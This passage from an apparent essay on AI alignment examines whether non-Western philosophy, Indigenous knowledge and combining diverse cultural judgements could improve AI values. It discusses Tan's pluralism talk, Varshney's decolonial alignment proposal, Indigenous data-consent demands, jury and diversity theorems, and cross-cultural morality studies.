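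The Pirahã differ from other peoples in many ways besides their number words. Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi (2022) addressed this problem in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* by testing 30 adults from a single population, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, among whom some adults can count much higher than others. The participants matched quantities exactly only within the range they could count, and estimated beyond it.

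So having the right words can make a kind of thinking possible, or at least much easier. But English already has number words. Support for claim A would have to come from a language with a tool that English lacks and alignment researchers need. Lamentillo's suggestion about evidentiality is a candidate. A language that makes speakers mark how they know something may keep them more alert to their sources, but English speakers can say "I saw" or "I heard", and a developer can require a model to label its sources in any language.

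Such tools can also spread without their original language. Europeans learned to write numbers with ten digits from Arabic authors, who had learned it from India, and very few of the Europeans knew Sanskrit. This is a good precedent for premise 4, since European arithmetic badly needed the idea. It also suggests that a handful of translators can give a field the contact it needs with an idea.

### When translated words do not match

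Two languages may both have a word for something but differ in what the word covers. This concern motivated the Cagliari Statement, which Çimendereli and colleagues drafted at a conference on experimental philosophy, a field that tests philosophical concepts by asking ordinary people about cases. They use the term "cross-linguistic deference" for a model's reliance on English usage when it works in other languages.

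Suppose a coach can explain a ski jump perfectly but can't perform it. English and Japanese speakers can differ on whether the coach knows how to do it, because their phrases for "knowing how" don't mean the same thing. A model that uses one concept for both languages will misrepresent one group of speakers, but a model that follows each group will contradict itself when someone translates the question. When researchers put such cases to leading chatbots in both languages, the answers diverged between the languages and were also internally inconsistent.

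Developers write instructions for models using words such as "honest" and "harmful", and they may not notice that a word is ambiguous until a translator has to choose between its meanings. Translation can expose the ambiguity, but it doesn't show which meaning the developer should have chosen. Aheng, the AI agent that criticised the Statement, asked for one case in which following majority usage had protected a minority's usage that another method lost. Contesi didn't offer one in reply.

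### Tan's case for philosophical pluralism

Tan Zhi Xuan argued for premise 4 in a 2020 talk at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Tan was then a doctoral student at MIT, studying how to infer people's motives with probabilistic programs. The talk described alignment research as a "philosophical bubble" and identified five tendencies in it:

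| Tendency | What researchers tend to assume | What they neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Connectionism | The weights of neural networks are the best place to store knowledge | Symbols that work like a language |
| Behaviourism | A system can learn to imitate people from large amounts of data | Reasoning with abstract models of the world |
| Humean motivation | Desires, modelled as rewards, move people to act | Acting on reasons, commitments and principles |
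| Decision-theoretic rationality | Being rational means maximising expected value | Logic, argument, and asking what it makes sense to value |
| Consequentialism | Only outcomes matter morally | Duties, agreements, and attitudes such as respect |

Tan attributed the first three partly to the recent success of deep learning, and the last two to the influence of economics, computer science and effective altruism. Tan called the list subjective. It was based on what the field's newsletter and main forum highlighted, not on a count of papers.

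Even if the list is accurate, it doesn't yet show a need for non-Western philosophy, because nearly everything in the right-hand column has well-known Western defenders. Kant wrote about acting on principle, and AI researchers built symbolic systems for decades before deep learning became dominant. An alignment team could correct much of the imbalance by hiring Western philosophers and symbolic AI researchers.

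Tan gave four reasons for alignment researchers to study a wider range of philosophical traditions. Researchers who study only familiar philosophy will miss ideas found elsewhere. Those who are unsure which moral view is right should spread their efforts across several plausible ones. Political actors who disagree about morality are more likely to accept an AI system that accommodates their views. Finally, people are entitled to choose their own values and ideals.

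Only the streetlight argument bears directly on claim A, because it is about finding better ideas. Spreading effort across moral views reduces the risk of betting on the wrong one, which is a reason for caution even if no new method turns up. The last two reasons concern acceptance and fairness. Tan found the last one the most compelling, so someone who rejected claim A could still agree with much of the talk.

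### Confucian norms and Buddhist concepts

Tan's main example of a missing idea came from Confucian ethics. Game theorists usually explain social norms by their usefulness. Drivers, for example, keep to one side of the road because they need to coordinate, and either side would do. On this account, people have preferences first, and norms arise from their attempts to satisfy them.

The Confucian concept of *li*, roughly ritual propriety or etiquette, suggests that norms come first and shape much of what individuals value. Tan drew on the philosopher Kwong-loi Shun, who argues that rituals may be mere conventions and still be necessary for expressing, or even understanding, attitudes such as reverence. A mourner at a funeral shows respect by following forms that others recognise. Without such forms, it is unclear what showing respect would consist of.

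The usual plan for alignment is to infer each person's preferences and then balance them across society. Tan suggested also modelling how people acquire their values, through observation, instruction, ritual and punishment. A system that had learned why people in a town remove their shoes indoors might handle a new situation, such as a visitor with an artificial leg, better than one that had learned only how strongly each resident preferred the custom.

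The Buddhist example concerns a problem known as an ontological shift. An AI system's goal depends on how it represents the world, and that representation may change as the system learns. Suppose a conservation agency tells a system to keep a species of frog above 1,000 animals. There are 1,200, so the goal is met. Then genetic tests show that the frogs belong to two species of 600 each, and it is no longer clear what the system should do to meet the goal.

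Madhyamaka, a school of Buddhist philosophy, holds that every description of the world is a convention and none is ultimately true, though some are better at relieving suffering. Tan inferred that a system could treat a change in its concepts as a choice made for a purpose, instead of something that happens to it. In the frog example, the choice would depend on why the agency wanted 1,000 animals. If the aim was a healthy breeding population, the system should probably count each species separately.

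One reader of the talk was horrified by this, because an AI allowed to revise its concepts to suit its purposes could do something terrible and then redefine its terms to excuse it. The reader wanted some concepts to stay fixed. Tan's version does need a similar constraint, because choosing concepts to serve a purpose is safe only if the purpose stays fixed. In the Buddhist texts that purpose is relieving suffering, but an AI developer would have to justify choosing it.

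Tan called this an open research area and said the field still lacked a theory of when and how a system should change its representation. Tan also noted the resemblance to conceptual engineering, a recent movement in Western philosophy that revises concepts to serve particular ends. So here too, a researcher could have reached a similar starting point without the Buddhist text.

Tan also pointed to a paper that had already used such a source. Agarwal and Edelman asked whether a conscious AI could function well without suffering, and drew on the Buddhist idea that suffering comes from identifying with a model of oneself. They proposed that a system that stopped identifying with its self-model would not suffer. Tan thought their definition of suffering was imprecise and open to dispute. Their paper concerns AI welfare, which is a separate question from whether an AI does what it should.

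### What became of the idea about norms

Four years later, Tan developed the argument about norms with Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats people's values as preferences and rationality as satisfying them as far as possible, and aims to align AI with those preferences.

They argue that a preference records that someone ranks one option above another but not why, so it doesn't distinguish finding an act cruel from finding it dull. People also hold values that they can't place on a single scale, such as loyalty to a friend and fairness to a stranger, so a single score may not be able to represent what they care about. Rational choice theory also doesn't settle which preferences should count, since a sadist with consistent preferences satisfies its rules.

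One proposal is to align each AI system with standards that suit its social role. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. For example, a customer with a cold may strongly prefer antibiotics. A system that served the customer's preferences would supply them, while one that followed the standards of a good pharmacist would refuse and explain that antibiotics don't work on viruses.

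Judging by Tan's 2020 talk, the idea about norms probably did not come from Confucius alone, since at least two Western sources led to a similar one. Tan grew up finding much Confucian thought pointless and oppressive, and came to accept the idea partly after finding something similar in the work of the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. The talk also cited *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, which connected individual preferences to social norms without using any Confucian source.

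No step of the 2024 argument depends on a Confucian premise. It argues against rational choice theory and expected utility theory, and its proposal that those affected should agree on standards resembles contractualism, the Western tradition that justifies rules by what people could accept. The most distinctively Confucian claim in the talk was that norms matter in themselves because they make respect possible. That claim plays a much smaller part in the later paper, where standards have authority because people agree on them and because they help people with different values live together.

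Confucian thought may still have helped by making Tan suspicious of an assumption that most colleagues accepted, and a field can benefit a good deal from one such skeptic. But this is evidence that a varied background prompted a useful question, not that the answer was unavailable in English.

### Does alignment need a theory of the good?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the newsletter that Tan had drawn on, replied that the argument depended on what alignment is. Shah agreed that if researchers had to define "the good" and then build an AI to maximise it, the field was too narrow and would benefit from more traditions. But Shah thought the main task was to find a general method for building systems that do a particular task the way the person who set it intended. Market forces, regulation and public pressure could then determine what people used such systems for, as they do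 with other technology.

On this view, aligning an AI doesn't require answering most of the hard philosophical questions. An AI asked to book a cheap flight to Lagos has to understand that the user doesn't want four changes and a night in an airport, but it doesn't have to know what makes a human life go well.

Tan answered that following common sense might be about as hard as defining the good. Common sense includes ideas of what is polite, fair or cruel, and people can't specify those without making value judgements. Tan added that developers were already putting AI into roles with no clear boundary, such as personal assistants and care robots. If a daughter asks a care robot to help her father with lunch, her meaning includes how hard to press him if he refuses to eat, and families differ widely on that.

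Shah wasn't persuaded, because children learn common sense without any explicit theory of ethics, and a machine might too. Another reader objected that children also learn right from wrong. Shah agreed, but said the two plans differ in how much error they can tolerate. An AI that maximises a definition of the good as hard as it can will exploit any flaw in that definition, whereas a system that does limited tasks sensibly can have a slightly wrong idea of "sensible" and still do little harm.

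This seems to be the central disagreement, and the answer depends on how developers use AI. Shah's point is strong for bounded tasks, and Shah's expectation that models would learn from pretraining what people want has held up fairly well. The point is weaker for an agent that works unsupervised for days, because small misjudgements can add up before anyone checks them.

Even if Tan is right about the care robot, the robot still needs information about how this family treats its elders. Confucian philosophy might help a developer notice the question, but the daughter and her father would know more about the answer. The objection to Shah may therefore support claim B, or consulting users, more than it supports adding traditions to the research.

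Shah also doubted that the field should spread out yet. Shah thought that a million alignment researchers should certainly try many approaches but five almost certainly shouldn't, and that the field in 2020 was closer to the smaller size. Shah therefore wanted it to concentrate on deep learning, which was how people were most likely to build powerful AI. The argument about the field's size has weakened as the field has grown.

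### Old texts or living students

Another reader accepted that alignment has philosophical problems but doubted that any existing literature would solve them. The reader said that some choices in building an AI are ethical ones on which no culture has a better answer than another, so including many perspectives is simply a fair way to decide. Other problems, in the reader's view, are technical and need "bespoke" philosophy. A Buddhist text may be very interesting to someone reading it with hindsight but far too imprecise to specify how a machine should revise its goals.

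The reader didn't think Anglo-American philosophy was any better in this respect. The work would probably look like analytic philosophy on the surface, because it has to be precise, but it could still benefit from people with different ways of thinking. So the reader was "a lot less excited" about the world's philosophical literature than about the people studying it today.

Someone who has studied an ancient author can look at a failed training method and suggest a change, which the ancient author can't do. This fits *Beyond Preferences*, where the help came from a researcher who knew both Confucian ethics and reinforcement learning. It also fits the Hong–Page result, in which a newcomer helps by continuing from where the group is stuck.

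Old texts may help to bring such people in. A blogger who writes about Chinese classics for the online community closest to alignment research said that Chinese readers sometimes sent messages saying these posts, more than anything else, had made them feel welcome. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns a community of readers, not research results. If their experience is typical, though, the classics might help alignment more by attracting people than through any argument they contain.

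### Duties that depend on context

*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to build an alignment method from a non-Western source. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, argues that AI companies repeat a colonial habit when they treat their own ethics as right for everyone. Companies instruct models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but Varshney asks to whom the models should be helpful or harmless, and who decides.

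Instead of universal instructions, Varshney draws on a distinction in Hindu thought between two parts of *dharma*, or right conduct. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* applies to everyone and includes telling the truth and not harming living things, while *viśeṣa-dharma* depends on a person's situation, including their position, skills and relationships. A soldier can believe in not harming others and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor can believe in honesty and still lie to protect a patient from shock.

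Hindu tradition often teaches these particular duties through stories. Someone facing a dilemma between a father and a son looks for a similar one in the epics and reasons from it. They may also extend the comparison to a teacher and a student. Varshney contrasts this with current alignment methods, which start from explicit instructions.

Varshney sets four requirements. Developers should be able to adjust a model to the values of the community that uses it. Those values should come from the community and depend on context. People should be able to express them in forms other than commandments. And the method should be cheap enough for small organisations. Jacaranda Health, which runs a service for mothers in East Africa, shows that the first requirement is feasible with a model whose weights are public. It trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens of Swahili and then tuned it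 to answer local questions about health and farming.

The technical proposal relies on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way of adjusting a model. A language model contains large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Instead of changing a matrix *W*, the developer leaves it alone and trains a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *B* could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* could have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they would contain 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% as many as *W*. A community could afford to train a correction for its own values and add it to a public library of corrections.

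Another program, the orchestrator, would choose which corrections to apply to each request. Varshney suggests using a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks an option, receives a score, and learns which options score well in which situations. A hospital's chatbot might apply one correction when talking to a nurse and another when talking to a patient's child.

When Varshney wrote, researchers had demonstrated such an orchestrator in earlier alignment work but not with large language models. Turning stories, dance or painting into training material was also an unsolved problem. A companion paper, *Alignment Studio* (2024), illustrates part of the approach by aligning a company's internal chatbot with its business conduct guidelines. This is a reasonable first exercise, but aligning a model with a conduct code's explicit rules doesn't show that it can learn values from an epic.

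The proposal has other problems. The bandit needs a score, and whoever sets it decides what counts as right in each context. Varshney admits that no benchmarks exist for context-specific harms, and that the doctrine of karma doesn't help because it rarely specifies how good and bad conduct are scored. A system that relaxes a rule for soldiers or doctors must also identify them, and users can lie about their jobs.

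Varshney also acknowledges that critics object to the tradition itself. Duties that depend on a person's station have a troubling history in a society that oppressed Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste order. Varshney cites the reply that caste can be separated from Hinduism, and concedes that the paper's description of the tradition may be idealised. An AI developer would still have to decide which contexts may change a duty. Occupation seems acceptable and birth does not, but the distinction between common and particular duties isn't enough to separate the two.

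Varshney and *Beyond Preferences* reach similar conclusions from different starting points. Both propose that the standards for an AI should depend on its role and that the people it affects should help shape them. This agreement is mildly encouraging, since an idea that appears in separate traditions is less likely to be one culture's quirk. But it also weakens the case that alignment researchers needed either tradition in particular.

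### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Collecting a tradition's texts may not capture whatever is useful in it. Indigenous peoples often pass on knowledge of crops and wild plants by word of mouth, in languages that few scientists speak. Other knowledge exists mainly in practice. An essay about Polynesian navigation can describe how a navigator feels the swell through the hull of the canoe, but reading it won't teach someone to do it. A knowledge system also includes ways of testing and teaching, and a transcript usually includes the conclusions without much of the rest.

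Knowledge is also unevenly spread within a community. The researcher in the Gitksan study interviewed men and women from several villages, but none was a publicly acknowledged specialist in herbal healing. Illnesses were also hard to translate because cultures describe symptoms and causes differently. A model trained on this record would learn what some Gitksan people were willing to tell a visitor, described in the visitor's categories.

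Some of the gaps are deliberate. The same study found that certain groups keep their healing knowledge private because they fear outsiders will appropriate it. More data collection would not fill these gaps, because the communities have already decided not to share the knowledge.

### What Indigenous groups asked for in 2026

In July 2026 the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, held a panel on AI in Geneva. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus told the Mechanism that governments, academics and companies were already making datasets from Indigenous languages and knowledge without consent (*EMRIP19*, 2026). The Caucus asked for free, prior and informed consent, the standard in the UN's 2007 declaration on Indigenous rights, which means that people must properly understand the work and be able to refuse it before it starts.

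The Caucus added that one person can't give this consent by ticking a box, because the knowledge belongs to a community, which should decide through its own customary law. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who collects text from the web, since a speaker may willingly post a traditional story online without having the authority to license it. The Caucus also asked for money for infrastructure and AI tools under communities' direct control.

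Other speakers wanted inclusion as well as protection. According to the United Nations transcript of the panel, Maren Storslett of the Sami Parliament in Norway wanted new Norwegian language models to reflect Sami life, and warned that unrepresentative data could lead to wrong health assessments. Storslett wanted this inclusion to come with real influence over how developers collect and use data about the Sami.

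Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, presented similar hopes and warnings to the Forum's 2026 session. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports Ibrahim's view that AI can help communities detect fires and illegal mining. But people who map land with drones or satellites without consulting its inhabitants can reveal where sacred sites are, and withdrawing consent achieves little once that information is public.

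Lack of money limits what communities can do for themselves. Lars Ailo Bongo, who leads the Sámi AI Lab, told Mongabay that some Sami developers want to build models aligned with Sami values, but there is no budget to hire them. Anyone who believes claim A might start by funding these developers, who could bring both technical skill and knowledge of another tradition.

Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of the United Nations University argued in the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle* (2026) that Indigenous people should sit on the bodies that set standards and audit AI systems, with the power to decide which kinds of AI are acceptable in Indigenous contexts. They also argued that communities should share some knowledge only under their own rules, and that some should be "not digitized at all". These were their own views, not UN policy.

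UNESCO has backed a less restrictive arrangement, the data commons, in which a community sets the terms for using its linguistic and cultural data. In October it published the conclusions of a meeting on data commons with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) notes that this has so far produced a discussion and a six-month training programme for five or six Indigenous-led projects, but no binding rules.

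These demands weaken Claim B if communities withhold their text or attach conditions that a single global model can't meet, such as use only by members. Claim A can still hold if a community refuses, because a researcher from that community can bring habits of reasoning to an alignment team, and decide case by case what to explain to colleagues, without handing over the knowledge itself as data.

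Getting a community's consent takes time, and in some places little time is left. In the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction*, Bascompte called for large projects with communities to document medicinal knowledge before it vanishes. A community might agree to such a project for the sake of its grandchildren but still not want the recordings used to train AI. Researchers would then have to keep the recordings out of training data, and make sure that whoever holds the archive in thirty years does the same.

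## When differing judgements correct one another's errors

A tradition might also help alignment without holding any idea that the others lack. Premise 5 is that people who judge independently and differently make different mistakes, so combining their judgements partly cancels those mistakes. Applied to values, this would mean that every tradition's view of what matters is imperfect, and that an average of many such views is more accurate than most of them are alone. These judges don't need to interact, whereas Hong and Page's solvers had to continue one another's work.

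### Why an average can beat the people behind it

Suppose three people guess the distance to a village that is 10 kilometres away. They guess 6, 12 and 15, so their average guess is 11. Statisticians often square errors so that overestimates and underestimates of the same size count equally and large errors get extra weight. The three squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15, while the squared error of the average guess is 1.

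The difference between 15 and 1 is the variance of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean: (25 + 1 + 16)/3 = 14. This is not a coincidence. For any set of guesses,

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance

To see why, call the truth *θ*, a person's guess *s* and the average guess *c*. Each person's error splits into two parts:

*s* − *θ* = (*s* − *c*) + (*c* − *θ*)

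Squaring both sides gives (*s* − *c*)² + 2(*s* − *c*)(*c* − *θ*) + (*c* − *θ*)². When we average this over the whole group, the middle term disappears because the guesses above *c* exactly balance those below it. This leaves the variance plus the crowd's squared error.

Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. In *Making the Difference*, Page (2007) illustrated it with seven analysts' predictions of when American football teams would pick each of twelve players in the 2005 draft. The analysts' squared errors averaged 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the crowd's squared error was the difference, 34.4. The best single analyst had an error of 75. A crowd can never do worse than its members on average, because the variance is never negative. This crowd also beat its best member, but that doesn't always happen.

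### More variety can mean worse guesses

Page concluded that diversity matters "just as much as individual ability". The equation gives the two terms equal weight, but Romaniega points out that nobody can change one while holding the other fixed, because both depend on the same guesses. The table shows what happens when a fourth person joins the three in the example.

| Guesses (truth = 10) | Average guess | Average individual error | Variance | Crowd's error |
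|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 15 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 6, 12, 15 and 40 | 18.25 | 236.3 | 168.2 | 68.1 |
| 6, 12, 15 and 4 | 9.25 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 0.6 |
| 6, 12, 15 and 11.5 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 1.3 |

The wild guess of 40 multiplies the variance by 12 and the crowd's error by 68. Because the crowd's error can't be negative, the variance can never exceed the average individual error. Past a certain point, a group's guesses can therefore become more varied only if they also become less accurate on average.

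In the last two rows, the newcomer who guesses 4 is further from the truth than anyone else but improves the average, while the one who guesses 11.5 is closer than anyone else but makes the average slightly worse. The original three guess too high on average, so they need someone who guesses too low. But if they knew their average was too high, they could correct it themselves.

Page has sometimes overlooked this. Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page said that "the madness of crowds comes from like-minded individuals who are all incorrect". The group with the guess of 40 is badly wrong, though its members are not at all like-minded. But in a later book, Page advised against simply choosing the most diverse group of forecasters, because its members would have to be less accurate.

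### When a majority is likely to be right

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a similar result about voting in 1785. His jury theorem has these conditions:

- The voters choose between two options by majority, and one option is correct.
- Every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
- The voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

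If all these conditions hold, a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time, because with that many voters the share who are right is usually close enough to 60% to be more than half.

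The theorem works just as strongly in reverse. If each of 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. When the question is about a distance, someone can measure the road to find out whether the voters tend to be right or wrong, but nobody has a set of known correct answers for checking judgements about values.

Majority voting also works less well when members differ in skill. An adviser who is right 90% of the time does worse by deferring to a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, since that majority is right only 79% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats such differences as the main threat to the idea that larger groups judge better, but it also gives the reply that any measure of competence may mislead. A group that excludes people without university degrees may lose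 some of its best judges, and the same could be true of a developer who consults only professional ethicists.

### Errors that everyone shares

Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot prevents voters from copying one another, but they may still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared methods, and a shared language with its concepts among the causes of such shared errors. This supports premise 5, because judges who speak different languages have one fewer reason to make the same mistake.

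Averaging does not remove an error that everyone makes. If the three travellers had all read a map that added 5 kilometres, they would have guessed 11, 17 and 20. The variance would still be 14, but the crowd's error would be 36 instead of 1.

Partly shared errors set a limit on what numbers can achieve. Suppose that judges are right on average, that each one's errors have variance *σ*², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The expected squared error of the average of *n* judges is then

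*σ*²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρσ*²

As *n* grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches *ρσ*². With a correlation of 0.25, even infinitely many judges do no better than four independent ones. If *ρ* fell to 0.1, they would do as well as ten independent judges. A developer who already has thousands of similar raters would therefore gain almost nothing from a thousand more, but could gain much from raters whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs. This is the strongest form of the argument for varied judgement, and it depends on the new raters being about as accurate as the existing ones.

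The same is true of votes. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's independence condition fails in courtrooms and many expert panels because the members all rely on one body of evidence. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the rest, and each juror is right 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% when it is misleading. A very large jury will be right in nearly all the sound cases and wrong in nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy will level off at 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem that allows for this, in which large groups are fallible but still more accurate than small ones.

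Cultures share errors too, because they borrow from one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If forty peoples learned a rule from the same missionaries, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to forty. Language models could create a new version of the problem. If a model trained mostly on English writes web pages in Amharic and Quechua, or translates pages into them, and a developer then collects those pages, the new training data will contain more languages but many of the same mistakes.

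People who explain their reasons to one another gain information, so each may judge better. But they also come to rely on the same sources, so their remaining errors become more alike.

### Do values have a true answer?

Both theorems assume that there is a correct answer, just as Hong and Page's model assumed a shared value function. Suppose the three numbers are now percentages, and three traditions hold that adults should give 6%, 12% and 15% of their income to their ageing parents. Whether the average, 11%, is a better answer than any of these depends on what, if anything, would make an answer correct.

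One possibility is that moral facts exist, whatever people believe. *The Relativistic Car*, a philosophy paper on self-driving vehicles, explains that on this universalist view, an act is either right for every culture or wrong for every culture. If two cultures disagree about whether it is right or wrong, one of them is mistaken. On this view, both theorems apply to values. If the right figure is 10%, then 11% is closer to it than any of the three traditions' figures.

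Nobody could confirm this. The variance of the three answers is 14, so the crowd's error is 14 less than the average individual error. But the average individual error might be 15 or 1,500, and we can't tell which from the answers. People everywhere may also share some moral errors. Humans created every tradition on record, so if humans tend to undervalue animals, adding more traditions may not correct that error.

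A second possibility is that there are no such facts, but nearly all societies accept a common core of values. A "correct" answer then describes this core accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry allows for something like this. A jury theorem can use a moral standard that people have constructed, as long as the standard exists before the vote and doesn't depend on it.

Combining sources helps here because descriptions of a society's values contain many ordinary mistakes. A translator chooses the wrong word, or a visitor speaks only to the chiefs. Different sources contain different mistakes, so a developer who combines them will get a better picture of what people accept. But that picture covers only what the sources have in common. If all three traditions agree that adults should support their parents, the core includes that duty but not the percentage.

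The remaining possibility is that there are neither moral facts nor a common core. Relativists hold that an act can be right for members of one culture and wrong for members of another. If they are right, there is no true value *θ* to estimate, and 11% is only a compromise. The algebra still works if the compromise replaces *θ*. The crowd's error is then zero by definition, and the average individual error equals the variance, 14. The variance, which the theorem subtracts from the average individual error when there is a true value, now measures how far people are on average from the compromise they have to accept.

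### Seven rules in sixty societies

Whether a common core exists is partly an empirical question. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested whether all societies approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They drew a random sample of 60 societies across six regions from an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed accounts of how a people live. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

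Their search found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Readers recorded whether each paragraph showed that people thought any of the seven behaviours morally good or bad.

| Behaviour | Societies where readers found approval (%) | Paragraphs showing approval | Paragraphs showing disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 90 | 218 | 1 |
| Helping family | 78 | 214 | 0 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 127 | 0 |
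| Returning favours and injuries | 72 | 151 | 0 |
| Respecting superiors | 58 | 133 | 0 |
| Being brave | 53 | 101 | 0 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15 | 17 | 0 |

The behaviour counted as good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win admiration as a show of dominance, though seven other paragraphs showed that people there approved of respecting property. The low figures further down the table probably reflect gaps in the record, since the readers tended to find more of the seven rules when the archive had more paragraphs about a society.

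The coding made approval fairly easy to find, since just mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted. Two of the three readers co-wrote the study. The third, who didn't know the hypothesis, agreed with them only moderately at first about which paragraphs were relevant. But the readers never disagreed about whether a paragraph showed approval or disapproval, so different coding would probably not turn up many counterexamples.

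A more serious limitation is that the rules are so broad. Helping family included avenging a relative's death, and helping one's group included going to war for it. Societies also varied in who could own what, and Curry and colleagues count other people among the things owned. A society that protected slaveholders' claims could therefore count as agreeing with one that had abolished slavery.

Curry and colleagues argue that natural selection and culture produced these rules because people everywhere face the same problems of cooperation. If so, this common cause would have produced the same agreement whether or not the rules were right, so the 60 societies are far from 60 independent pieces of evidence about moral truth. The study is much stronger evidence that societies share a common moral core.

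In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies, using software that counts words associated with each rule. They again found most of the seven in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. This check is useful but not fully independent, because Curry worked on both studies, both used the same archive, and the people who proposed words for the software already knew the theory. Counting words can also show that people care about loyalty without showing whom they think they owe it to.

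In a comment published with the 2019 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom noted that the list leaves out sex and the treatment of the dead, which people also moralise about but which seem to have little to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that much of sexual morality may serve cooperation, and that the question needs more research. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* raises a similar doubt about whether existing frameworks cover the moral concerns of non-Western societies. It starts instead from lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment, including lists from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel, and uses AI models to sort the acts into categories.

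Curry and colleagues left purity off their list because they didn't think it was a distinct kind of cooperation. This omission is particularly important because it may make humanity look more united than it is. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) describes a questionnaire study in which purity was the moral concern most strongly related to cultural differences. People endorsed it more in societies that were less Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

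### Where countries agree and where they part

The rules in the ethnographies are general, but an AI system has to make particular choices. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million such choices through an online game in ten languages. In each scenario, a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone, and players chose who should die. The scenarios varied in nine features, such as the number of people, their ages, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

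Players worldwide strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were spared 49 percentage points more often than old ones. But when Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by how similarly their players chose, they found three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. In the Southern cluster, made up of Latin America, France and some places once under French rule, players had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. Because countries within a cluster chose similarly, the 130 countries probably provide far fewer than 130 independent judgements.

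In more unequal countries, players favoured people of high status more strongly. This could be a local error that judgements from elsewhere would correct, but only if moral facts exist. Otherwise, it is just something those players value. Even a preference found around the world may not settle what a car should do. In 2017, for example, a German government commission proposed prohibiting any choice between victims based on age.

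A later study makes it easier to tell disagreement from error. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) gave 70,000 people three versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves five. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto another track, where it kills one worker. Loop is the same, except that the worker's body stops the trolley. In Footbridge, someone pushes a large man into the trolley's path. On average across countries, 81% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

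The size of the gap between Switch and Loop varied a lot among countries with few participants but was similar among those with many, as one would expect if most of the variation came from chance. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with many participants. Asking more people reduces random error, but it doesn't remove real differences between countries.

Both studies relied on volunteers who found the website. In the trolley study, Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. Some of the agreement between countries may therefore come from similar kinds of people volunteering in each, and nationally representative samples might differ more.

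These studies support a common core of broad rules much better than a common ranking of those rules. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure rankings, but their impression was that societies differed on whether family came before group, and that the duty of revenge sometimes outweighed solidarity. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on the paper, described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. Both accepted fairness as a rule, but each thought the division that paid them more was fairer. The player who did more work preferred to divide the money in proportion to work, and the other preferred to divide it equally.

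Averaging also requires someone to decide what each tradition's judgement is. The philosopher David Wong, another of the commentators, doubted that every serious conflict between values has a single correct resolution, and gave an example from within Confucianism. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that a son should follow what is right, even against his father. A developer including the Confucian view in an average would have to choose between these teachings or average them first.

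## How training on more languages and cultures changes a model's values

A model trained on many traditions can learn from both Confucius and Xunzi, so its developer might not have to choose between them. Claim B is that such a model's values would end up closer to humanity's. This requires that text from more cultures change the model's tendencies during pretraining, and that enough of the change survive post-training to affect what the model does. Researchers have studied both stages, but most of their experiments varied something other than the range of cultures.

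### What pretraining text does to later behaviour

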